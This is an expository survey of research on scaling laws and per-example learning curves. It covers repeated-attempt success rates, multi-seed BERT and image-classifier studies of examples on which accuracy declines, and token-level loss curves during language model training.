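A learner that picks up rules can learn many examples at once. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies a model in which hidden rules generate the data in several layers. The learner first has to detect the rules of the lowest layer through correlations, which makes the remaining layers easier to reconstruct. Error therefore follows an S-shaped curve. It stays high until the amount of data reaches a threshold that grows exponentially with the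 number of layers, and then it drops. Experiments with deep networks of a type used for images confirmed this pattern. Abrupt individual curves like these therefore average to a smooth power law only if their learning times are spread out widely enough.

### Repeated attempts at the same questions

The clearest measured case of exponentials that average to a power law comes from language models that answer the same question many times. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses data that Brown and colleagues collected with Pythia, a family of open language models. The models made many attempts at each of 128 questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH. A question counts as solved after k attempts if at least one of them is correct.

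If a model answers a question correctly with probability q on each independent attempt, it fails on all k attempts with probability (1 − q)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Yet the average over questions followed a power law, with the negative logarithm of the average success rate proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. When few questions remain unsolved, this quantity is almost equal to the average failure rate.

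Both can be true if, for example, the values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts. By then, the failure probability is about 10^(−30) for a question with q = 0.5, but still 0.91 for one with q = 0.001.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved two theorems that make the connection general. According to one, a hard tail is sufficient for a power law. If the density of q near zero is approximately C · q^(b−1), then for large k

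−log(average success rate) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b).

The other theorem is the converse, and it needs some mild regularity conditions. If −log(average success rate) ≈ A · k^(−b) for large k, then the density of q near zero must be approximately

(A / Γ(b)) · q^(b−1).

The exponent b measures how quickly very hard questions become rare. The share of questions with a success probability below some small t is proportional to t^b. With b = 1, making t a hundred times smaller makes that share a hundred times smaller, but with b = 0.5 the share shrinks only tenfold. Smaller values of b therefore mean more very hard questions and slower progress from extra attempts. The same rule holds for Hutter's memoriser, with an example's frequency in place of q. For the frequencies in the table above, b = 0.5 and C = 0.5, so C · Γ(b) is 0.886, the coefficient he found.

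In this setting, we can infer something about the individual questions from the average because we know the shape of their curves. Independent attempts guarantee an exponential on each question, so the exponential curves that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted are mostly a check. The distribution of q is the more informative measurement, and it did have the kind of tail near zero that the theorems require. For training, nobody knows the shape of the individual curves in advance, so we can't make the same inference from the average.

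The tail is also the hardest part to measure. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at a question and never succeeds, q could be 0.00001 or zero. The difference matters because a group of questions with q = 0 would make the average failure rate level off. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth distribution that puts the right share of questions below the smallest measurable value. On the Pythia data, the exponent derived from this distribution was close to that of a straight line through the averages. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method was about ten times more accurate than fitting a line. With only 128 questions, however, no power law could continue forever, because the hardest solvable question would eventually determine how fast the average failure rate falls.

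They can only guess why the tail exists. One suggestion is that benchmark designers deliberately choose questions with a spread of difficulty. Another is that researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern like a power law than a failure to find one. Both seem plausible, and in either case the exponent would depend as much on how people select questions as on the language models.

The number of attempts is not a training resource. The model does not change between attempts, so its probability q of answering a question correctly on each attempt stays the same. The chance of failing all k attempts cannot rise with k, by definition, because an extra attempt never undoes an earlier success. Extra training, however, changes q and could lower it on some questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the mathematics of averaging, but it does not test accuracy monotonicity or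 the pointwise scaling law. Repeated attempts are also useful only if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a program that checks proofs. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that training loss may also be a sum of many terms that fall at different rates, but their data cannot show whether it is.

### How training changes the hard tail

To connect training with repeated attempts, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies a model that can be solved mathematically. The learner fits a linear function with d parameters to n training examples. The true outputs for each input scatter around a mean, with variance inversely proportional to a number τ. This number varies between inputs, following a Gamma distribution whose density near zero is proportional to τ^(β/2−1), so a smaller β means more inputs with very noisy outputs.

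At test time, the learner makes one prediction. The tester then draws k fresh outputs for the same input, and the learner succeeds if any of them is within a fixed distance of its prediction. With language models, the correct answer is fixed and the model's output varies instead, but Levi argues that this difference affects only the constants, not the exponents.

A failure on all k attempts can have two causes. The outputs may be so noisy that few of them land near any prediction, or the prediction itself may be far from the mean. Levi derives one term for each:

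average failure rate ≈ P · k^(−β) + P_n · k^(−γ(n)).

P and P_n do not depend on k, and γ(n) is roughly inversely proportional to the mean squared error of the predictions. For large k, the term with the smaller exponent dominates, so the observed exponent is the smaller of β and γ(n).

Suppose β = 3 and γ(n) = 1. When n is much larger than d, the average squared error is proportional to 1/n, so tripling the training data raises γ(n) to about 3. The observed exponent rises from 1 to 3, so extra attempts reduce the failure rate much faster. More data after that would still lower the failure rate, but would not make it fall faster with k, because noise in the outputs now limits the exponent. Levi advises spending compute on training until the exponent levels off, and then on extra attempts.

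The formula is only approximate for very large k. If the outputs for some input hardly vary and the prediction is off by more than the permitted distance, nearly every attempt fails. The Gamma distribution puts no upper limit on τ, so there are always some inputs like this, and they eventually make the average fall more slowly than any power of k.

Levi found the predicted pattern in two experiments. The exponent for repeated attempts rose with the amount of training data and then levelled off. The first experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people have labelled, so disagreement between the labellers can serve as the noise. Levi trained only the last layer of an existing image network. In the second, a small language model learned from a larger model's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 questions from GSM8K.

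These results describe how success probabilities are distributed over examples, not how the probability changes for any one example. Training could make a few easy examples harder and still raise the exponent by thinning out the hard tail. More data can also hurt Levi's learner, whose average squared error shows double descent with a peak near n = d. Levi treats the difficulty of the task as fixed, but notes that stronger language models may simplify a reasoning task and so change the tail.

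## Experiments that train the same model many times

The most direct test of accuracy monotonicity is to train many models at each level of the training resource and check whether the share of models that answer each example correctly ever falls as the resource grows. Only repeated runs can distinguish a real decline on one example from an unlucky seed. The method takes a lot of compute, and few groups have used it. Two studies established it. A 2021 study compared language models of different sizes, and a 2022 study followed image classifiers through training. Both found examples on which accuracy falls. Researchers have since trained larger models from several seeds, but mostly to see how much the averages vary.

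### Five sizes of BERT

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that was then a standard tool for classifying text. BERT is first pretrained to fill in missing words in a large body of text, then fine-tuned briefly on labelled examples of one task. Both stages involve chance, so the researchers pretrained ten models from different seeds at each of five sizes, from Mini with 4 layers to Large with 24. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 50 models per size for each task. Pretraining alone took about 3,840 hours on an eight-core Google TPU, even though they shortened the text passages to save compute.

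The main task was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average accuracy rose from 74.3% for Mini to 83.8% for Large. On 4.5% of the examples, a single Large model was wrong and a single model of the next size down, Base, was right. The reverse was true on 7% of the examples.

Those losses could all come from random differences between training runs. Two Base models that shared a pretraining seed but not a fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of examples, although their average accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. When the pretraining seeds also differed, the models disagreed on nearly 11%. If half of such disagreements are losses, replacing one Base model with another loses 4% to 5% of examples, the same as moving from Base to Large.

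### Separating real declines from luck

Even after averaging over ten models per size, a larger size can appear less accurate by chance. If two sizes both have a true pointwise accuracy of 0.5 on an example, the larger size will appear at least 40 percentage points worse about 5.8% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues estimated the number of false alarms with mixed groups. For each example, let D be the measured accuracy of the ten larger models minus that of the ten smaller ones. Then put five larger and five smaller models in group A, put the other ten in group B, and let D′ be the accuracy of A minus that of B. The two groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is luck. For any negative threshold t, the researchers proved that

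share of examples that really decline ≥ expected value of (share with D ≤ t − share with D′ ≤ t).

The proof handles each example separately. Replacing five of the larger models on the plus side of D with smaller ones, and five of the smaller models on the minus side with larger ones, turns D into D′. If the larger size is at least as accurate on the example, both replacements tend to lower the difference, so D′ is at least as likely as D to fall below t, and the example adds zero or less to the right-hand side. An example on which accuracy really declines adds at most one. Summing over all examples gives the inequality.

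The proof requires independent models, but five fine-tuned models that share a pretraining seed are not independent. Zhong and colleagues constructed an example where this matters. A tenth of the small pretrained models are always right on a given example after fine-tuning and the rest are always wrong, while every large one is right in a fifth of its fine-tuning runs. Average accuracy on the example is therefore higher for the large size, at 0.2 against 0.1. But with two pretrained models per size, there is a 1% chance that both small ones are always right, and accuracy then appears to fall by 80 points from the small size to the large one. The mixed groups never differ by that much. To avoid the problem, they combined the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model into a single predictor, which left ten independent predictors per size.

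From Mini to Large, accuracy fell by at least 40 points on 4.22% of MNLI examples, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups. Subtracting the second figure from the first implies that Large is worse than Mini on at least about 3.9% of examples, even though its overall accuracy is about ten points higher. The researchers estimate that choosing the most favourable threshold after seeing the data inflates this bound by roughly a tenth, so correcting for it would give about 3.5%. The true share could be much higher, because the method misses most small declines.

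The looser method of treating all 50 models as independent raises the lower bound on declines to 6% of examples and gives improvements on at least 21%. On the other two tasks, the same method gives declines on at least 3.6% of examples for recognising paraphrased questions and 2.0% for judging the sentiment of film reviews. These lower bounds are about as large as the net gains in average accuracy on those tasks, which were 3.7 and 2.0 points.

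The mixed groups also let the test work with far fewer pretrained models. With two per size, the bound for Mini against Large is still 1.9%. A standard procedure, which tests every example separately and then corrects for the number of tests, finds nothing with two models per size and 1.9% with ten. For Base against Large, it finds nothing even with ten. The mixed groups do better because they use the whole test set to estimate how often luck produces a large fall. This is rare, because nearly every model gives the same answer on most examples.

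### Wrong labels, and declines that continue

Zhong and colleagues checked how much of the decline comes from mislabelled examples, on which accuracy should fall as models improve. They took the examples on which Large was at least 90 points less accurate than Mini and mixed them with other examples from the same test. One of the researchers then judged 100 labels per task without knowing which group each example came from.

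| Task | Label correct, declining examples | Label correct, other examples | Label wrong, declining examples | Label wrong, other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66% | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Film reviews | 55% | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Paraphrased questions | 60% | 87% | 10% | 1% |

The remaining labels were debatable, or the researcher was unsure. Bad labels are more common among the declining examples, but most of the labels there are right. On MNLI, examples with a fall of at least 90 points make up 0.91% of the test. If two thirds of them are correctly labelled, Mini nearly always gets about 0.6% of the test right that Large nearly always gets wrong. With only around 50 declining examples sampled per task, the 66% could be off by 13 points either way. A second researcher repeated the exercise and reached the same conclusion. Neither researcher could see what the correctly labelled declining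 examples had in common.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for what they call momentum in accuracy changes by comparing each example's gain from Mini to Medium with its gain from Medium to Large. The correlation over all examples was zero, but this is misleading because an example whose accuracy has already risen from 0 to 1 has no room to improve. Among examples with similar accuracy at Medium, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.33. For three sizes closer together, it was between 0.07 and 0.40. An example that loses accuracy at one step is therefore somewhat more likely than others to lose accuracy at the next. The effect is weak, but it gives no reason to expect that a slightly larger model will regain the lost accuracy.

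### Which seeds matter

The same models show where the randomness comes from. If a recipe's accuracy on an example is a, its error can be written as

1 − a = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term, the squared bias, is large when most seeds get the example wrong. The second is the variance over seeds, and Zhong and colleagues split it into a part due to pretraining and a part due to fine-tuning. The table gives the averages on MNLI in percentage points:

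| Size | Average error | Variance from fine-tuning | Variance from pretraining | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 20.3 |
| Small | 23.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 17.9 |
| Medium | 21.1 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| Base | 18.7 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| Large | 16.1 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 11.1 |

In each row, the last three columns add up to the average error. Two independent models differ on an example with probability 2a(1 − a), so their rate of disagreement is twice the total variance. For Large, that is 10%, which matches the direct count.

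Fine-tuning is the larger source of noise at every model size, and for Large it accounts for about six sevenths of the variance. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, a team that can pretrain only one large model can still measure most of the noise by fine-tuning that model repeatedly. But the team could not tell whether a decline in accuracy on a given example comes from the training recipe or from that one pretraining run.

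### Image classifiers followed through training

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun and colleagues used training time as the resource, which saves a lot of compute because a single run supplies a model for every stage of training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained each of two standard network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, 50 times. Each run made 30 passes through a random 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and they tested the model twice per pass. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, they trained three designs from ten seeds each.

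They sorted examples into four types by their accuracy profiles. Those with a non-monotonicity score above 0.1 form one type, and each of the others goes to the nearest of three templates:

- **Easy** examples have an accuracy close to 1 throughout. A shed painted like a school bus is one, although nothing quite like it need occur in the training data.
- **Hard** examples have an accuracy close to 0 throughout.
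- **Compatible** examples have a pointwise accuracy close to global accuracy at every stage.

Many ImageNet examples were compatible. This surprised Kaplun and colleagues, since a network might have learned each example in one sudden step. But if those steps came at different times in different runs, averaging over the runs would give the same gradual profile.

A noticeable share of examples was non-monotone, and the network design made little difference. But when the researchers pretrained the same networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10's and fine-tuned them on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, non-monotone examples almost disappeared and most examples became compatible. Networks with and without pretraining had quite different profiles even at the same global accuracy.

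The counts of non-monotone examples are less reliable than Zhong and colleagues' bound, because Kaplun and colleagues had no baseline for chance. With ten seeds, an example's measured accuracy on ImageNet moves in steps of 0.1, so an example can cross the threshold if two runs switch from the right answer to a wrong one at a single checkpoint. The CIFAR-10 profiles are more reliable because they come from 50 runs and were smoothed. The contrast between networks with and without pretraining is probably real too, though the pretrained networks had half as many checkpoints and so fewer chances to show a random fall. Mixed groups of early and late models would have shown how much of the remaining non-monotonicity was noise.

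### CIFAR-10-Neg

Kaplun and colleagues then collected non-monotone examples into a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. They started from the test images of CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. To remove images with wrong or ambiguous labels, they fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions, on CIFAR-10 and kept only the images it classified correctly. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, computed a non-monotonicity score for every remaining image, and took the 100 highest-scoring images in each class.

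As training raises networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on the 1,000 images in CIFAR-10-Neg falls by about 20 points.

The researchers chose the 1,000 images in CIFAR-10-Neg because accuracy fell on them, so the fall is not a discovery, and the dataset cannot be used to estimate how common such images are. Some of the images must also have got their high scores by luck, which would exaggerate the fall in the networks used to select them. But luck is not the main cause, because DenseNet-121 played no part in the selection and its accuracy fell in much the same way. The most valuable result of the exercise is that two quite different designs get worse on the same images.

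The filter keeps only images whose labels match the predictions of fully fine-tuned CLIP, so CLIP's 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg is not evidence about pretraining. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet also improve on CIFAR-10-Neg as they improve on CIFAR-10, which is better evidence because the filter did not use them. But CINIC-10 takes many of its images from ImageNet, so some of the test images may have been in these networks' pretraining data. The filter also misses labeling errors when CLIP predicts the same wrong label, and it discards correctly labeled images that CLIP misclassifies, which may include some of the most interesting cases of declining accuracy.

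### Accuracy on the line, and off it

CIFAR-10-Neg was meant as a counterexample to a well-known regularity. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on test data like their training data with their accuracy on data from elsewhere, such as satellite images and wildlife photographs. The two usually rose together along a nearly straight line, though the relationship was weaker in some cases, including some artificially corrupted images and a set of tissue slides. Such a line is not evidence of accuracy monotonicity, because it relates two averages, and either average can rise while accuracy on some examples falls.

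*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) later showed that models with higher accuracy on familiar data sometimes have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data, even in datasets not built to produce this effect. In such cases, the common practice of choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data misses the models that do best on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), a study of subgroups within a dataset, describes a relation that curves into a moon shape when models can exploit misleading cues.

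The largest search for such cases is by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several tasks and recorded which examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for the subset of unfamiliar test examples on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with accuracy on familiar data.

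For models trained to detect any abnormality in chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 scans from an unfamiliar hospital system, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The better models therefore tended to be less accurate on that subset as a whole, which was more than three quarters of the scans, but did well enough on the rest to be more accurate overall. For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on 1,000 images, about 16% of the test. For sketches of everyday objects, the researchers found only a small subset, about 6% of the test, with a correlation as low as −0.3.

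Salaudeen and colleagues also selected on the outcome, but more carefully, choosing each subset with one set of models and measuring the correlation on others. The negative correlation on chest X-rays was weaker but still present when the two sets of models had no network designs in common. General difficulty does not explain it, because the correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. A preference for one of the two answers does not seem to explain it either, since scans without an abnormality made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole set.

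If accuracy on a group of examples falls, it must fall on at least one example in the group. But these results do not test accuracy monotonicity as defined, because the models differed in design, pretraining and settings, not just in the amount of the resource. The study does undermine the looser belief that a better model is better on nearly everything, though how far is somewhat uncertain. The preprint describes the usual positive correlation as "often an artifact" of averaging, while the conference abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues says only that it "can be".

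One exception resembles the effect of pretraining on CIFAR-10. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models trained on images and text from the web, without further training on the task, accuracy on the selected subsets rose with accuracy on the familiar data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, since both sets may be equally unfamiliar to such models, or both may have been in the training data.

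### Why accuracy falls

Labels partly explain why stronger models do worse on some examples. One of Kaplun and colleagues' photographs shows a Dalmatian with a football and is labelled "Dalmatian". Weaker networks recognise only the dog, while stronger ones also recognise the ball and assign it some of the probability. The label is correct but names only one of the two objects. Zhong and colleagues' check suggests that faulty or debatable labels account for perhaps a third of the sharpest declines on MNLI, which leaves most of them unexplained.

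Weak models may also be right for bad reasons. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, from 2024, gives direct evidence that networks rely on crude cues early in training and later drop them. The researchers edited images of one class so that simple statistics, such as average pixel values and how pairs of pixels vary together, matched those of another class. After about a thousand training steps, one network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% by chance. By the end of training, the figure had often fallen below chance. In the same way, a network would classify an ordinary image correctly early in training and incorrectly later if the image's colours were typical of the right class but its details were typical of the wrong one.

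Kaplun and colleagues suggest a particular version of this, in which networks learn texture before shape. Their example is a coffee mug with a picture of a Dalmatian on it, which weaker networks misclassify but stronger ones do not. In this example, however, accuracy improves as networks get stronger. Learning texture first can explain a decline only where the texture favours the correct label and the shape does not, and it is unclear how often that happens.

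The remaining possibility is that something is wrong with the training. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports such a case, in which networks were trained on images with misleading cues, such as handwritten digits whose colour is a more reliable clue to the answer in training than in the test. Accuracy on data like the training set and accuracy on the test data rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the relation turned negative when many were. Stopping training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels made the relation positive again, so a developer could avoid declines of this sort.

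The effect of pretraining on CIFAR-10 supports the same explanation, but it did not fully carry over to Zhong and colleagues' study, where every model was pretrained and accuracy still fell on at least 4% of examples. The reason is unclear because the studies differ in too many respects. Zhong and colleagues used text and increased model size, while the CIFAR-10 study used images and increased training time. On present evidence, reliance on crude cues seems the best explanation for declines on correctly labelled examples. It is still a guess for any particular example, because nobody has shown which cues the small BERT models used on the examples they got right.

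### Language models with many seeds

BERT-Large has about 340 million parameters, far fewer than the language models in general use today. The closest thing to a modern successor is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of models released for research on training. It has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 saved checkpoints per run.

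Average accuracy varied little between seeds, apart from two of the ten largest runs, in which the loss had spiked, but individual answers varied a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after some 1,000 training steps, then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose different answers about 37% of the time, if they use all the options equally. A researcher would need more seeds to find real declines here than with BERT. Average accuracy also fell for a while in the later part of training at every size except the largest, which further complicates the search for real declines.

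Agreement falls after its early peak because the models stop relying on the same simple rule. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from five of the PolyPythias seeds assigned to possible next tokens. Between steps 16 and 256, the models grew more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they grew apart as they began to use context in different ways. Average loss fell throughout. Larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had begun. For rare tokens, the models ended further apart than they started, so comparisons of single runs are least trustworthy for those tokens.

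Sometimes the results from different seeds split into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds for each network size. The training sequences had at most 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer sequences well and others failed almost completely, with few in between.

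In four-layer networks, average accuracy on the long sequences first fell and then rose as the layers got wider. Among successful runs, accuracy rose steadily with width, but the average initially fell because fewer runs succeeded. Pointwise accuracy can therefore decline because a larger network is less likely to find the right solution, even if successful runs don't get worse.

Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Pretraining it many times would have taken too much compute, so they made 80 versions, each with its last layers randomly reset, and continued training them. On a multiple-choice exam, some versions scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at or above chance. With 1.5 billion parameters and the same data, all the versions scored around chance or above.

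Such splits make it especially risky to use few seeds. If 70% of runs learn a skill, three runs will all succeed or all fail 37% of the time, which would hide the variation. A run that has not learned the skill fails on every example that needs it, so testing more examples does not make up for having few seeds.

### What is missing at larger scale

Larger models have been pretrained repeatedly, but only to study averages. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrains a model with 1.3 billion parameters using eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied widely between seeds, even when the researchers fixed the order of the data and changed only the starting weights. The largest set is probably in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which uses ten seeds of a model with 7 billion parameters to find out how large a difference in benchmark scores must be to be meaningful. According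 to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints are not public.

Most large experiments have a single run per setting. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs of its 3-billion-parameter models because of the cost, except for the most important setting, which has three seeds. In that setting, the measured effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the three seeds.

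Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat, and repeated runs show that a single run per version can mislead. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose errors on 1,000 test examples seemed to fall from 49 to 35 as the amount of training data grew. With three new seeds, the average was about 40 errors at every amount. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers tried. They would need about 17 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of five points.

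Nobody appears to have repeated Zhong and colleagues' design with language models of a billion parameters or more. The design uses several model sizes, several pretraining seeds at each size, and a count of declining examples corrected for chance. It also appears untested whether pretraining at today's scale removes most declines, as pretraining did for small image classifiers.

Some of the work could start now with existing models. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) computed the probabilities that eight of the largest PolyPythias models give to the answers of about 32,000 benchmark questions at ten stages of training. It used them to estimate how noisy each question is, but the same probabilities could be used to find the questions on which accuracy falls. The Delphi models would also work, since most budgets have three seeds and the mixed-group method can work with two. They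 would need an easier benchmark than GSM8K, because they fail most of its problems, which leaves few on which accuracy could fall.

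## Token-by-token measurements during language model training

Every token in a held-out text is a test example for a language model, with the preceding text as the input and the token as the answer. Researchers who save copies of a model during training can track its loss on each of a million tokens without training anything extra. They can also compare separate models of increasing size, or models trained on increasing amounts of data. In all these cases, the average of the per-token curves follows a power law, though individual curves may not.

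Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, conclude that the loss on a token mostly drops once, within a short stretch of training, and that the average loss is smooth because different tokens drop at different times. They used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They have good evidence that the times vary widely, but weaker evidence for a single drop per token, because their method assumes it.

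| What grows | What they trained | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | one model with 1.5 billion parameters | up to 300 billion tokens |
| Training data | 50 runs of a model with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, each on 10 billion tokens | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

In the second and third rows, the training settings were tuned separately for each budget or model size. This is standard practice for scaling laws, but it means that a token's loss can change because of the new settings rather than because of more data or a larger model.

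### A drop and its learning time

Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the loss on each token:

loss at a = ℓ + Δ · [1 − σ(λ · (a − τ))], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here a is the amount of the resource, such as the number of training steps. The loss falls from a plateau at ℓ + Δ to a lower one at ℓ. The learning time τ is when the loss is halfway down, and λ sets how abrupt the drop is. The middle 80% of the drop takes 4.4/λ steps.

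Suppose a model's probability for a token rises from 1% to 50%, so that the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.69. With τ = 20,000 and λ = 0.01, the loss is still about 4.6 at step 19,000, passes 2.65 at step 20,000, and is close to 0.69 by step 21,000. A power law, by contrast, falls fastest at the beginning and then ever more slowly.

On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, those in mathematical text later, and those in reasoning problems and code last. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed hundreds. When Wang and colleagues followed a few representative tokens through three runs with different seeds, the model learned each one at about the same time in every run.

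### Rebuilding the average

The slope of a fitted sigmoid is a short pulse centred on the learning time, with height Δλ/4 and total area Δ. Adding up the pulses of all tokens gives the speed at which the average loss falls. Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's own pulse with one average pulse g, which leaves only the timing to differ between tokens:

speed of the fall at a ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(a − τ) dτ,

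where p(τ) is the density of learning times. If the pulses are narrow, the average loss falls fastest where the most learning times lie. For the reducible loss to follow a^(−α), the density must then fall roughly as τ^(−α−1). The measured density was close to a power law, and the rebuilt curve closely matched the real one for steps, data and model size.

The main models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ordinary networks with 19 million parameters, using three mixtures of data and two ways of splitting text into tokens. The rebuilt curves explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in how fast the loss fell.

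They also varied the difficulty of the data in an artificial task, where a network had to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths. When all lengths were equally common, the network learned the short ones first, and the average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following a power law. So the shape of the average loss curve depends on the mix of easy and hard examples.

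Learning times are also useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues measured them in one run on real text, then gave extra weight to passages with many tokens whose loss was due to drop in the next stage of training. Validation loss fell 11% faster. In the arithmetic task, similar changes let the model reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. The loss on examples dropped earlier, but their pulses were about as high as before, as the theory predicts.

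### What the sigmoid assumes

A sigmoid can change in only one direction, so the fitted curve shows a single change even if a token's loss falls, rises and falls again. If the loss falls in five small stages, the curve shows one broad drop. The average of the fitted curves was almost exactly right, but individual curves could still be inaccurate because errors on different tokens can cancel.

The similarity of the pulses is weak evidence for the same reason. All fitted pulses have the same shape apart from their height and width. Wang and colleagues report that the pulses for seven kinds of text had nearly the same shape, but each pulse was an average over many tokens.

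Wang and colleagues allowed Δ to be negative, so that a sigmoid could rise, but neither their main text nor their appendix reports how many tokens had rising losses. The median fitted drop was about 0.8, which suggests that the loss fell on most tokens, but it could have risen on a large minority without making the reconstruction less accurate. For example, if at every stage of training the loss fell by 1 on six tokens for every four on which it rose by 1, the average pulse would have a fifth of the height of a single drop and exactly the same shape. The formula would then work as well as if no token's loss had risen. Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of a million tokens, so anyone could count how many rose.

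The reconstruction rules out the possibility that the loss on every token followed the same power law without noise, because all the fitted learning times would then be equal and the rebuilt average would be one sigmoid. It does not rule out a mixture in which many tokens follow power laws of their own. Wang and colleagues reject individual power laws because the representative curves do not look like power laws, but they do not report how often a power law would have fitted a token better than a sigmoid.

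### How much averaging a power law needs

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reaches a more mixed conclusion from the open language model OLMo-2. Its token losses varied widely, were often noisy, and had no obvious shared shape, which is equally evidence against a universal sigmoid and a universal power law. But a power law approximated the losses of a substantial fraction of tokens well. The average loss followed a clean power law only when taken over a "critical mass" of tokens, and the fit error shrank rapidly as more tokens were added.

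These two results are less contradictory than they look, because either formula can fit a noisy falling curve fairly well. A fair comparison would fit both formulas to the first part of each token's curve and test how well each predicts the rest. Until someone does this, it seems too strong to claim that individual tokens do not follow power laws, though it is safe to say that they do not all follow the same one.

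A simple calculation gives an idea of the critical mass. Suppose each token's loss drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, and 10% of tokens have not yet dropped. The average loss over 100 randomly chosen tokens will typically differ from its expected value by 30%. The typical error falls to 7% with 2,000 tokens and 0.3% with a million. More tokens are needed later in training. When only 1% have yet to drop, the average over 2,000 tokens is typically off by 22%.

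A long document's loss can therefore roughly follow a power law even if no single token's loss does. Real documents probably need more tokens for this than calculated, because tokens in the same text tend to depend on the same knowledge, so their losses drop together.

### The quantisation model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed that a smooth average hides individual steps. In this model, a network's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which might be a fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most frequently used quanta first.

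Suppose the k-th quantum is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and no token needs more than one quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the exponent for model size is α. If a network must train on a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for data is α/(α+1). Hutter's memorising learner has the same data exponent and needs only one relevant example.

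The exponent for data should therefore be slightly smaller than the one for model size. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, from which the theory predicts about 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many other studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

They also built a task with the required structure. It had 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies, and each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and at very different times, while the average loss fell smoothly.

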